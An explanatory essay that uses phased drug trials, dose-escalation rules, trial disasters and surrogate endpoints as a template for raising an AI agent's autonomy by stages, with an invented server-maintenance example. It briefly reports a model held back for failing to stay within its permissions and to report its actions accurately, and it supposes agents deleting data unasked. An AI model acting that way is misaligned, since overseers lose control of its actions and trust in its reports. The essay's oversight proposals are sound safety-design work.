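# Phased clinical trials and conditional drug approval as a template for staged AI autonomy

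## How drugs are approved and why AI agents are compared with them

A company tests a new medicine on animals, then on a few dozen people, then on hundreds or thousands, and at several points a government regulator can refuse to let the next step begin. Some drugs go on sale early on the condition that a later trial confirms their benefit, and the regulator can withdraw approval if the trial does not confirm it. Since 2023, some scientists and officials have suggested handling artificial intelligence in much the same way.

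Most of their proposals concern the release of new AI models. The drug system might also serve as a template for deciding how much an AI agent may do on its own. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions to carry out tasks, such as running commands or sending orders, rather than only answering questions. Its autonomy is how much it may do without a person's prior approval. Staged autonomy means raising that amount gradually as evidence about the agent's conduct comes in.

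### The path of one drug

Suppose a company has a compound that lowers blood pressure in rats. Before testing it in people in the United States, the company must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that regulates medicines. Under the federal rules in eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*, the company is the drug's sponsor, the party that starts a clinical trial and takes responsibility for it. According to *Step 3*, the FDA's public guide to clinical research, the application must include the animal results with any signs of toxicity, a description of how the company makes the drug, the plan for each proposed trial, and any existing human data.

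FDA staff then have 30 days to object, and if they don't, the trial may begin, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011). They object by imposing a clinical hold, which delays or stops the trial. They can do so if the risk to participants is unreasonable, the doctors running the trial are unqualified, the material for volunteers is misleading, or the sponsor has left out too much about the risks. Holds are rare. More often, staff send comments meant to improve the trial, which the sponsor may ignore as long as the trial meets federal standards.

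An ethics board must also review the trial. In the United States this is usually an institutional review board, which is responsible for the rights, safety and well-being of participants. The sponsor commits to this review in its application, as the 1987 text in FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* shows. Investigators, usually doctors at hospitals or clinics, normally give participants the drug, rather than the sponsor doing so. The sponsor may hand other duties, such as monitoring the trial, to a contract research organisation.

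The trials have three phases, which may overlap. Phase 1 generally enrolls 20 to 80 people, Phase 2 no more than several hundred, and Phase 3 several hundred to several thousand. The FDA estimates that about 70 per cent of drugs move from Phase 1 to Phase 2, and that only about a third of those go on to Phase 3. During the trials, the sponsor may not sell the drug commercially or promote it as safe or effective, and every package carries a warning that the law limits the drug to investigational use. The sponsor needs written permission from the FDA to charge participants for the drug, and the price may cover only the direct cost of supplying it.

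If the results hold up, the sponsor files a new drug application with all the animal and human data, according to a Florida Department of Health factsheet. The FDA's guide gives two large, controlled trials as the minimum, although since 1997 the law has also let the agency accept one such trial with confirmatory evidence. On the agency's review team, medical officers read the clinical data, statisticians check the trials' design and analysis, and pharmacologists and chemists examine the animal studies and the compound. For a hard case, the agency may call an advisory committee, a panel of outside experts who hear the sponsor and the FDA's staff, usually in public, and then vote. The agency makes the decision and does not have to follow the vote.

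The FDA controls which drugs enter the market and what companies may claim about them. Each approval covers the use on the drug's label. A licensed doctor decides which patients get the drug and may also prescribe it for a use the FDA has never reviewed, a practice that the federal rules on trials expressly exempt.

After a drug goes on sale, the FDA collects reports of harmful side effects and inspects factories. It can also require further trials (often called Phase 4), order changes to the label or take the drug off the market.

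Throughout the process, the burden of proof lies with the sponsor, not the FDA. The sponsor has to show that the risk to the first volunteers is reasonable, and later that the drug works and its benefits outweigh its harms. What happens if the FDA does nothing depends on the stage. The first trial can go ahead after 30 days without a response, but no one may sell a new drug until the agency approves it. Once the drug is on sale, the approval stands until someone removes it. Anyone who copies the system for AI would have to decide what happens at each stage if the reviewer does nothing.

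*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) calls this kind of arrangement approval regulation, which it defines as a regime in which a regulator makes a firm test its product and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may go on to the next activity. Compulsory testing and the regulator's veto strengthen each other. A regulator who needs test results for a decision can dictate how firms produce them, and a firm that expects the regulator's standard to be higher than its own will test more. According to the paper, most of the cost comes from the experiments rather than the agency's decision. Many rules include only testing or only a veto. For instance, a 2023 United States executive order required developers of powerful AI models to report certain test results to the government, but no permission depended on those results.

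### From a Senate hearing to an executive order

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of current AI, brought the comparison to Congress on 16 May 2023, at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on rules for AI. The other witnesses were Sam Altman of OpenAI and Christina Montgomery of IBM (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). When Senator John Kennedy pressed for details, Marcus proposed a safety review like the FDA's before widespread deployment, according to Fox News' *Altman discusses his ‘greatest fears’ for AI at Senate hearing*. Marcus also wanted an agency that could monitor systems in use and recall faulty ones. In reply, Altman proposed an agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence (*Some quotes from Tuesday’s Senate hearing on AI*).

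Marcus (2023) gave more detail a month later in *Replies to Senate Queries*, suggesting that the right approach to large deployments was "perhaps something analogous to clinical trials for new medicines". A company would submit a safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that its system is safe enough, and outside experts would evaluate it and could demand more data. A small research deployment would need little more than registration, while larger ones would face much closer scrutiny. This staged scheme is closer to clinical trials than most later proposals, but its stages increase the scale of deployment, and Marcus did not discuss how freely the system may act.

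In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced that it was limiting the release of a new model, Mythos Preview, because the model could find and exploit security flaws in software. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that officials were studying an executive order under which future models of this sort would go through a process and be released once proven safe, "just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Law, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026).

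The executive order that President Trump eventually signed had little in common with FDA approval. He called off a signing ceremony on 21 May, telling reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, and signed a version on 2 June, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026). Developers may voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had pressed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* and Daily, Halse and colleagues' *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) say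 the 30 days end when the model is released to the public, but BGR says they end earlier, when it is released to other "trusted partners" of the government.

The testing scheme was voluntary in both the May draft and the order signed in June. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* states that both texts rule out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, and Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, describes the signed order as nearly identical to the leaked draft. Under the definition Carpenter and Ezell use, this is not approval regulation, because a developer may decline the testing and no official can refuse a release on the results. The testing is also limited to what a model can do in cyberattack and defence, for which agencies are to build a classified set of benchmarks. Senator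 Josh Hawley said he "would go farther" and cited his bill with Senator Richard Blumenthal that would require developers to take part in a federal evaluation programme.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, took up the comparison again in October 2026 on the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions*. *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026), in the magazine *Entrepreneur*, described his remarks as a call for an FDA-style approval system. *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports his argument that a company must convince the FDA before it can sell a new drug, at a cost of around a billion dollars, and that AI should face at least that much. Hinton guessed that perhaps a year or two remained before matters became much worse. *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 虎嗅网, reports that he had just come from a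 closed briefing for United States senators and liked the idea of moving the burden of proof onto the developer.

### Permission to release and permission to act

Hassett and Hinton both had in mind a requirement for approval before release, and so, for the most part, did the people who developed the idea in detail. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) applies the FDA's approach to foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which other companies build their products. The licensing proposals that Carpenter and Ezell list would cover developing models, deploying them or running large data centres.

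Permission to release a model determines whether other people may use it, while permission to act unsupervised applies to a particular agent in a particular setting. One company may use a released model to answer customers' questions, and another may use the same model to run its payments. A single approval at release would cover both uses, though they require very different degrees of trust. A developer can also use a model as an agent internally without ever releasing it, in which case an approval requirement at release would never apply.

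An episode from the weeks around Hinton's interview shows how the two get mixed up. 凤凰网 reported that OpenAI had shelved its newest model after testing, out of concern over whether it obeyed users and stayed within its permissions. Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at the company, had said that GPT-6.1 Astra was better at sustained, difficult tasks but still fell short in keeping to its permissions and reporting what it had done. These faults matter a good deal if the model works as an agent that can delete files unasked, and much less if a person approves every step. Holding back the whole model is a blunt remedy. Another is to release it and keep its autonomy low until the faults are gone.

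Drug approval corresponds to the release of an AI system. Staged autonomy more closely resembles the years before approval, when the sponsor must work within limits on how many people can receive the drug, at what dose and for how long.

### Five limits on autonomy

A regulator can cap a trial at 80 people because people can be counted. Capping an AI agent's autonomy requires similar quantities, and five are enough for most agents: which actions the agent may take, whether anyone can undo them, how much is at stake, how long the agent runs before a person reviews its work, and how many copies of it run at once.

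As an invented example, a company might use an AI agent to maintain its servers. At first, the agent only proposes fixes, and an engineer decides whether to carry them out. Eventually, it might change all the servers with nobody watching. The table compares these two extremes, and all its values are illustrative.

| Limit | What to measure | At first | One day, perhaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | The commands the agent may run | Reads logs, writes proposals | Installs updates, changes settings, deletes data |
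| Reversibility | Whether staff can undo an action, and how fast | Nothing to undo | Some deletions are final |
| Stakes | The largest loss one mistake could cause | An engineer's wasted hour | An outage for every customer |
| Time unreviewed | Hours of work between human checks | None | Several weeks |
| Copies | Agents running at the same time | One | One for each of 4,000 servers |

The limits have to be separate because an action can be mild by one measure and severe by another. Staff can reverse a restart of the payment system in minutes, but a restart at the busiest hour of the year costs a great deal of money. Deleting an old log file costs almost nothing, but no one can recover the file. A licence that allowed only "reversible actions" would permit the restart and forbid the deletion, when it should probably do the opposite.

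The limits on an agent's permission also multiply. Suppose an agent may install a routine update on one server, without review, for an hour. A bad update then takes down one machine. If 4,000 copies have the same permission, they can take down the company within the hour, because they all run the same model and are prone to the same misjudgement. The permitted action is the same in both cases, so a licence should cap the limits in combination as well as individually, much as a trial plan fixes the dose and the number of patients together.

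Time unreviewed is the easiest of the five to get wrong. Officially, the agent has no autonomy in its first months, because an engineer approves every proposal. But if the agent writes 300 proposals a day and the engineer spends two seconds approving each one, the agent is in effect already acting alone. The company would have to count the proposals that someone actually read. It could check this by including a few bad proposals to see whether the engineer rejects them.

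## Widening exposure step by step in Phases I to III

Drug sponsors test a new drug in three phases, each with its own purpose and design, and widen exposure from a few dozen people to several thousand. eCFR's *Phases of an investigation* defines Phase 1 as the stage in which investigators learn how the body processes the drug, how the drug affects the body, and which side effects appear as the dose rises. The participants may be patients or healthy volunteers. Early signs that the drug works are welcome but optional, and the main requirement is enough information to design a sound Phase 2 trial.

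Phase 2 tests whether the drug works against a particular disease. Investigators study patients with that disease, usually in trials with a control group, and also record the common short-term side effects. Phase 3 starts only after there is some evidence that the drug works. In this phase, the sponsor collects the information regulators need to weigh benefits against risks and the information doctors need on the label.

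This order keeps the number of people at risk roughly in line with how much investigators already know. Phase 1 usually enrolls at most about 80 people, which is enough to reveal a harm that affects one person in ten but far too few to show whether a drug prevents strokes.

Most drugs drop out before approval. Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024) covers 10,954 development programmes from 2014 to 2023, each for one drug and one disease. The pass rate was 47.3 per cent in Phase 1, 28.0 per cent in Phase 2 and 55.0 per cent in Phase 3, and regulators approved 91.8 per cent of applications. Together, these rates give a programme that enters Phase 1 a 6.7 per cent chance of approval. Norstella, Citeline's parent company, reports in *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* that this overall rate had fallen in each successive analysis. The decline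 may have paused, since the health data company IQVIA (2026) found that success rates held steady in 2025.

Phase II, the first phase in which a drug has to work in a controlled trial on patients, has the lowest pass rate. Companies drop some drugs for commercial reasons rather than because of bad results. Even so, a staged autonomy scheme in which every AI agent passed every stage would be little like drug development.

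### The 3+3 rule

Phase I has smaller steps within it. Nobody knows the right dose at the start, so investigators begin with a low dose and raise it in stages. Cancer trials have long relied on the 3+3 rule, under which investigators treat patients in groups of three and count dose-limiting toxicities, the side effects that the trial plan defines in advance as too serious to accept.

Three patients get a dose. If none has a dose-limiting toxicity, the next three get a higher dose. If one does, three more patients get the same dose, and the dose rises only if none of those three has a dose-limiting toxicity. If two or more patients at one dose have one, escalation stops. Investigators then usually treat the dose below as the maximum tolerated dose, the highest they will carry into later trials.

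The rule is simple enough to work out exactly how often it goes wrong. Suppose a dose causes a dose-limiting toxicity in a share p of patients, and each patient's reaction is independent of the others'. The trial can move past this dose by two routes. In one, the first three patients are all fine, which has probability (1 − p)³. In the other, exactly one of the first three has a toxicity, with probability 3p(1 − p)², and then the next three are all fine, with probability (1 − p)³. The total is:

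P(escalate) = (1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³

The chance of moving on is about 0.91 for a dose that harms 10 per cent of patients, 0.49 for one that harms 30 per cent and 0.17 for one that harms half.

A trial therefore has about a one in six chance of going past a dose that seriously harms half of patients. If the dose harms 30 per cent, the rate many cancer trials aim for, the chance is about one in two. The rule can also stop a trial at too low a dose. If a drug has five dose levels and each harms only 10 per cent of patients, about 39 per cent of trials would stop before clearing all five.

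A group of three patients provides very little evidence that a dose is safe. If none of the three has a toxicity, the true rate could still be as high as 63 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, because a dose that toxic would still cause no toxicities in about one in twenty groups of three. Small groups do protect patients, by limiting how many a bad dose can hurt before someone notices.

Some of the weakness arises because each decision uses only the results at the current dose. Under the continual reassessment method, statisticians assume a curve that links dose to the probability of toxicity and refit it to all the results after each group. As *Evaluation of Deviation From Planned Cohort Size and Operating Characteristics* explains, the next group gets the dose whose estimated probability of toxicity is closest to a target such as 20 or 30 per cent, so the dose can go down as well as up.

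Another newer design, the Bayesian optimal interval design (BOIN), does not need a dose-toxicity curve. Before the trial, the investigators choose a target toxicity rate, a lower rate that would suggest the dose is too weak, and a higher rate that is clearly too high. *A comparison of model-free phase I dose escalation designs* gives a formula that converts these three rates into two boundaries. With a target of 30 per cent and other rates of 18 and 42 per cent, the boundaries are about 24 and 36 per cent. If one of six patients has a toxicity (17 per cent), the rate is below the lower boundary, so the investigators raise the dose. They keep the dose the same if two of six do (33 per cent) and lower it if three do (50 per cent). Under the 3+3 design, two toxicities among six patients would have ended the escalation.

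*Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* describes an "overwhelming consensus" among statisticians that 3+3 is inferior to such designs. Yet *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology* found that 74 per cent of the cancer trials it reviewed from 2020 to 2022 still used 3+3, down from 88 per cent in an earlier review. The simplicity of 3+3 is probably part of its appeal, although *An overview of the BOIN design and its current extensions* describes BOIN as about equally simple to run.

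Statisticians compare these rules by simulation. *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics* (Ananthakrishnan, Green and colleagues, 2016) tested eleven designs on simulated drugs of known toxicity, measuring how often each design picked the right dose and how many patients it overdosed or underdosed. A company could test a promotion rule for AI agents the same way before relying on it, by simulating agents with known failure rates and counting how many bad agents the rule promotes and how many good ones it holds back.

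### Two trials that harmed their volunteers

On 13 March 2006, eight healthy young men at a trial unit in a London hospital received infusions ten minutes apart. Two got salt water, and six got TGN1412, an antibody that directly stimulates the immune system's T cells and had never been given to people before. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) reports that the six men on the drug developed severe headaches or back pain after about an hour, followed by fever and falling blood pressure. Within 16 hours all six were critically ill, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys. They all survived, but two needed long periods of intensive care.

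The drug caused the illness, but the dosing schedule determined how many men became ill. Staff gave the first infusion at eight o'clock and the last dose of the drug at nine. The earliest headache came 50 minutes after an infusion, so all or nearly all of the men had the drug in their blood before anyone could have known it was dangerous. Waiting two hours after dosing the first man would probably have spared the other five. The laboratory results didn't help either, because the plan was to send the blood samples taken eight hours after the infusion to an outside laboratory.

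According to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007), neither the British regulator's medical assessor nor the ethics committee queried the short intervals between participants' doses, even though the sponsor had mentioned the possibility of this kind of immune reaction in its documents and rated the risk as low. Volunteers were told in their information sheet that staff would stagger the doses "for practical reasons". The society recommended that every plan for a first trial in humans justify the interval between participants and state how long safety results take to arrive.

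Ten years later a trial in Rennes, France, failed more slowly. The research company Biotrial was testing the Portuguese firm Bial's drug BIA 10-2474, which blocks the enzyme FAAH. Six volunteers had taken a single dose of 100 mg without harm. Other groups then took the drug daily for ten days, at 2.5, 5, 10 and 20 mg, also without serious problems. In January 2016 a group of eight, six on the drug and two on placebo, started on 50 mg a day.

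On the evening of the fifth day, one volunteer went to hospital in a serious condition. The other five on the drug took their sixth dose at eight the next morning, before the first volunteer's brain scan results were available. The first volunteer died. Four of the others developed neurological symptoms, and two still had problems when they left hospital.

The *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (2016), written by experts convened by the French medicines agency (ANSM), identifies several faults in the design. The steps between doses grew from a doubling to a factor of 2.5 near the top, when smaller steps would have been more cautious. The drug blocked its target enzyme almost completely at 5 mg, so 50 mg was ten times the dose needed, and the plan went up to 100 mg. When the 50 mg group began, the latest measurements of how the body handled repeated doses came from the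 10 mg group. All the volunteers in a group took the drug at the same time. The trial was to stop if four of the eight volunteers in a group became severely ill, but two of the eight were on placebo, so that meant four of the six taking the drug.

None of this broke the rules of the day. Regulators had written the European guideline of 2007 in response to TGN1412, and it was about "potential high-risk" drugs, according to the European Medicines Agency's *'First-in-man' clinical trials guideline released for public consultation* (2007). The French committee concluded that BIA 10-2474 did not count as high-risk under the guideline's criteria, and companies had already developed more than ten drugs of the same kind. Precautions that apply only to products labelled as dangerous don't help when a dangerous product lacks the label, which could also happen with an AI agent built on a new version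 of a familiar model.

### Dosing one person first, and knowing when to stop

After the TGN1412 trial, a British government expert group recommended that trials of novel, potentially riskier drugs give the first dose to only one person and wait long enough for a reaction to develop before dosing anyone else, according to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*. *The New First-in-Human EMA Guideline* calls this sentinel dosing. Biotrial had used a form of it in Rennes for single doses but not for repeated ones.

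After Rennes, EMA's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017, in effect from February 2018) made it normal practice to dose one person before the rest of each group, including groups on repeated doses, unless the sponsor can justify an exception. Where the trial has a placebo, one person gets the drug and another gets the placebo first. The next group may not start until the previous group's safety results are in, and the sponsor can lengthen the review between groups more easily than shorten it. Under the guideline, sponsors should also consider smaller dose increases where the drug's effects rise steeply.

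The trial plan must also contain stopping rules, conditions written in advance under which dosing stops at once. In healthy volunteers, dosing stops if one person has a serious reaction, or if two people in the same group have severe but less dangerous reactions. The plan states whether each stop is temporary or final. If a dose level has triggered the rule that stops escalation, the sponsor may not simply try that level again.

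Under these rules the Rennes trial should have paused on the evening of the first hospital admission. But a reaction counts only if it is at least possibly related to the drug, and Biotrial did not at first think the volunteer's illness was related. The people running a trial have reasons to hope for another explanation. EMA therefore asks sponsors to consider including outside experts on the committee that reviews safety.

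Large Phase 3 trials often use an independent monitoring board, a group of doctors and statisticians with no stake in the product. At planned intervals, the board reviews results broken down by treatment group, which the sponsor and investigators cannot see. It can recommend ending the trial if the drug is harming people, if it is helping so clearly that the control group should get it too, or if the trial has no realistic chance of showing a benefit.

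Even a neutral board is more likely to see an effect that isn't there if it checks the results repeatedly. If a drug has no effect and the board checks five times, each time with the usual 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14 per cent. Trial statisticians therefore set stricter thresholds for the early checks.

Randomisation and blinding also guard against bias in the comparison. Randomisation leaves to chance who gets the drug, so doctors can't steer healthier patients towards it and make it look better than it is. Blinding keeps patients, and usually investigators, from knowing who got which treatment, so their hopes don't bias what they report. In an emergency, doctors must be able to find out at once what a patient took, because treatment may depend on it.

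### The rule of three

A trial with no serious harm at all still leaves room for a harm that was too rare to appear. How much room depends on the number of participants. If a drug harms a share p of the people who take it, and each case is independent, the chance that n people all escape is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians look for the highest rate at which such a clean result would still happen 5 per cent of the time:

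(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three. If n independent trials show no event, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence.

If none of 80 Phase 1 participants has a serious reaction, the rate of such reactions is therefore probably below 3.75 per cent, and with 3,000 people on the drug in Phase 3 that limit falls to 0.1 per cent. If a drug destroys the liver of one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 people on it has only about a 26 per cent chance of including even one such case, and investigators may well attribute a single case to chance. If a million people take the drug after approval, about a hundred will lose their livers. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case before approval, the sponsor would need 30,000 people on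 the drug, ten times as many as in this trial.

Rare harms therefore tend to appear only once a drug is on sale, so regulators keep collecting reports. They generally know which harms to look for, which helps. Carpenter and Ezell point out that researchers have studied liver damage from drugs for so long that regulators have standard measurements for it and well-tested ways to estimate its probability.

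### A ladder for the server agent

The invented company whose AI agent maintains its servers could use similar stages. It would run one copy of the agent throughout and keep it away from the payment system. The agent would advance to the next stage after a set number of results without a serious failure, such as an outage that customers notice, a permanent loss of data, or an action outside its permissions.

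| Stage | What the agent may do | When an engineer checks | Clean results needed | Serious failure rate probably below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Make a change after an engineer approves it | Before each change | 30 changes | 10% |
| 2 | Make changes that staff can undo | The next day | 300 changes | 1% |
| 3 | Resolve whole incidents, including by steps that staff cannot undo | The next day | 3,000 incidents | 0.1% |

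The last column is calculated with the rule of three, which holds only if failures are independent. That is doubtful for software that may repeat the same misjudgement in every similar case.

In the first stage, the company has to count what the agent proposed as well as what it did. If an engineer stops the agent from wiping a database, the agent has still failed. Counting only completed changes would measure the agent and the engineer together, and in stage two the engineer will no longer approve each change.

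The third stage works like a Phase 3 trial. The company's software randomly assigns each incoming incident to the agent or the engineers until the agent has handled 3,000 and the engineers about as many. Without random assignment, the staff would probably give the agent the easy incidents and keep the awkward ones, which would make the agent's record look better than it should. Someone who doesn't know who handled each incident then grades the results, although the agent's style may sometimes reveal which ones it handled.

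A comparison on this scale is good at detecting differences in common outcomes but poor at detecting differences in rare disasters. If the engineers fix 93 per cent of incidents at the first attempt and the agent fixes 90 per cent, the gap will be clear. But if the engineers cause one serious failure per 1,000 incidents, they will cause about three in the whole stage, and an agent that caused one or five might be just as safe.

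A company with 3,000 incidents a month could stay within a bound of 0.1 per cent and still have three serious failures every month. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each failure would do, so a clean record on ordinary servers is not enough to justify access to the payment system.

The company also needs a stopping rule, which could draw on the lessons of Rennes. After one serious failure, the agent immediately loses its permission to act alone. Someone outside the team that benefits from the agent then decides whether it was to blame. The rule might also pause the agent after two lesser failures of the same kind within a stage.

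After the pause, the company should limit how many times the agent can try again and keep failed attempts on the record, much as the EMA bans repeating a dose that has already triggered a stop. With enough attempts, almost any agent would pass. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 per cent has only about a 5 per cent chance of making 300 changes without a failure, but over twenty attempts its chance of at least one clean run is about 63 per cent.

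New permissions should start on one server, as a new drug starts with one person, and the wait before they spread has to be longer than the harm takes to show. In the London trial the harm appeared after about an hour, and in the Rennes trial after five days. An hour is probably enough for an update that crashes a machine, but too short for a logging change that fills the disk over three weeks or a broken backup that no one discovers until they need it. The company would have to list the slowest failures it can foresee and wait long enough for them to appear.

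### Raising one limit at a time

A drug's dose is measured in milligrams, and investigators usually assume that a higher dose is more toxic. An agent's autonomy has no single scale like this, because the company can raise each of the five limits (actions, reversibility, stakes, time unreviewed and copies) separately. With four settings for each limit, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and it is often unclear which of two is riskier, such as one copy that works unreviewed for a week or ten copies that someone checks every day.

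Cancer researchers who test two drugs together face a small version of this problem. Under the two-drug version of BOIN, when toxicity is low, the next group gets a higher dose of only one of the drugs. Phase 1 trials of a single drug also tend to raise the dose before they lengthen treatment. The Rennes trial shows why dose and duration need separate tests. A single dose of 100 mg did no visible harm, but one volunteer fell fatally ill after five daily doses of 50 mg. The French committee thought it likely that the drug had gradually built up in the brain.

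The company should also raise one limit at a time. If it allows the agent new commands and ten more copies in the same week and something breaks, it will not know which permission to take back. The damage could also be far larger, because the limits multiply. The ladder above mostly follows this rule. From the first stage to the second, only the time without review goes up, while the range of permitted changes shrinks. From the second to the third, the agent mainly gains permission to take steps that staff cannot undo. The limits on stakes and copies stay the same throughout these steps. Raising either would require a new count of clean incidents, because the existing 3,000 all come from one copy working away from the payment system.

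Raising one limit at a time is worth the extra time when the aim is to avoid a disaster during the test itself. Statisticians object that varying several factors at once yields more information from the same number of tests and shows how the factors interact, as they have taught since Ronald Fisher's work on crop experiments in the 1920s. That is good advice for a wheat field, where the worst plot loses a few sacks of grain. With the agent, the company would have to try combinations in which several limits are high before it had evidence that any one of them was safe. After a serious failure, however, the company can lower every limit at once, since the worst result is some extra work for the engineers.

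Raising an agent's limits step by step often doesn't take long. With four settings per limit, the agent needs fifteen steps to get from the lowest settings to the highest. If each step takes 300 clean changes and the agent makes 50 a day, all fifteen steps take 90 working days, far less than a drug's three phases.

The exception is the time between reviews. To learn how the agent behaves over three weeks without supervision, the company has to leave it alone for three weeks, which yields one observation. Three hundred such periods in a row would take one copy about 17 years. Running many copies side by side would be faster, but it would raise a second limit at the same time, and the copies might all make the same mistake. Evidence about long unsupervised work accumulates more slowly than any other kind, so the time between reviews should be the last limit the company raises very far.

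## Surrogate endpoints and AI test scores

Slow evidence is a familiar problem in drug development. Doctors prescribe blood pressure drugs to prevent strokes, but few patients have a stroke in any given year, so a trial that counts strokes needs thousands of people and several years. A trial that measures blood pressure can finish in months with a few hundred people.

The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), an official glossary, defines clinical benefit as a positive effect on how a person feels, functions or survives. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as blood pressure or tumour size, that investigators use in place of clinical benefit because they expect it to predict that benefit. An intermediate clinical endpoint is something patients experience, but it comes earlier than the outcome that matters most. Examples include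 exercise tolerance in heart failure patients and the date of delivery in pregnancy. The FDA approved Makena, a drug against premature birth, based on the date of delivery because it expected babies born later to be healthier.

The FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development* gives the agency's reasons for accepting surrogate endpoints in place of clinical outcomes. Trials that use surrogates can be smaller and faster, and waiting for the clinical outcome would sometimes be unethical. Patients with a fatal disease and no other treatment have the most to lose from a delay. Between 2010 and 2012, the agency approved 45 per cent of new drugs on the basis of a surrogate endpoint.

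The FDA grades surrogates by the evidence behind them. A candidate surrogate is still under study. A "reasonably likely" surrogate has a strong biological or epidemiological argument behind it but not enough clinical data to validate it. It can support only accelerated approval, the American form of conditional approval, after which the sponsor must run a confirmatory trial. A validated surrogate can support ordinary approval with no further proof of benefit. Blood pressure has this status for stroke because many trials of different drugs have shown that lowering it prevents strokes.

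### Prentice's criterion

Investigators have often accepted a surrogate because it correlated well with the outcome. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a stricter definition, under which a measurement is a surrogate only if a test of whether the treatment affects the measurement is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the outcome.

Prentice turned the definition into two conditions. Let t be the time since a patient joined the trial, x the treatment, S the patient's record on the surrogate up to that time, and λ the rate at which patients who are still alive at time t die. One condition is that the treatment's whole effect on survival passes through the surrogate. A doctor who knows a patient's surrogate record then learns nothing more about the risk of death from knowing which treatment the patient received:

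λ(t; S, x) = λ(t; S)

The surrogate must also carry some information about the risk of death:

λ(t; S) ≠ λ(t)

A surrogate that correlates with the outcome satisfies the inequality but may not satisfy the equation. Suppose half the patients with a disease have a warning sign in their blood. Within a year, 10 per cent of those with the sign die, compared with 2 per cent of those without it. A new drug clears the sign in most patients, but it also damages the heart, which kills a further 4 per cent of everyone who takes it.

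| Group | Patients with the sign | Deaths among those with it | Deaths among those without it | Deaths overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 50% | 10% | 2% | 6% |
| Drug | 10% | 14% | 6% | 6.8% |

In both groups, patients with the sign are still more likely to die than patients without it. Investigators who saw only the blood tests would expect the drug to cut deaths from 6 per cent to 2.8 per cent, but it raises them. Prentice's equation fails because patients with the same blood result are four percentage points more likely to die if they take the drug.

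A treatment can also improve a surrogate without affecting the disease. Paracetamol lowers the temperature of a patient with bacterial pneumonia but does not kill the bacteria.

Whether a measurement is a good surrogate therefore depends on the treatments being compared. Prentice thought blood pressure might be a good surrogate when comparing two drugs that lower it, but probably not for a cholesterol drug, which protects the heart by other means.

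Even a carefully defined surrogate may not satisfy the equation. Prentice considered using advanced breast cancer as a surrogate for death in trials of screening. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that the cancers it leaves out rarely kill, but narrow enough that a woman with an advanced cancer has the same chance of dying whether or not she was screened. Broadening the definition to meet the first condition makes the second harder to meet. Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about surrogate endpoints in general and cited a large prevention trial in which improvements in blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol did not bring the expected fall in deaths from heart disease.

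Molenberghs et al. (2002) note that Prentice's conditions are hard to verify, and *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the standard probably unrealistic. Many statisticians now compare whole trials instead. They estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate and on the outcome in each past trial, then check whether trials with larger effects on one had larger effects on the other. *Surrogate endpoints in mature B-cell neoplasms* calls this trial-level correlation. Patient-level correlation means only that patients who do well on the surrogate tend to do well later, which was also true of the invented drug.

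### Heartbeats, HIV and amyloid

Some people have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and doctors hoped that suppressing these beats with drugs would prevent sudden deaths. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, investigators first tried the drugs on each patient and kept only those for whom a drug suppressed the extra beats, about three-quarters of the patients recruited by March 1989. They then randomly assigned each remaining patient to that drug or a placebo.

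The investigators stopped two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1989 because too many of the patients taking them were dying. The final analysis covered 1,498 patients followed for an average of ten months. Of the 755 patients on the drugs, 63 (8.3 per cent) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent), according to NEJM Journal Watch. That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

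Patients could enter this comparison only if they had already responded well on the surrogate. Yet irregular heartbeats killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Fainting, chest pain and nonfatal repeat heart attacks were about equally common in both groups, so investigators would have missed the harm if they had not counted deaths.

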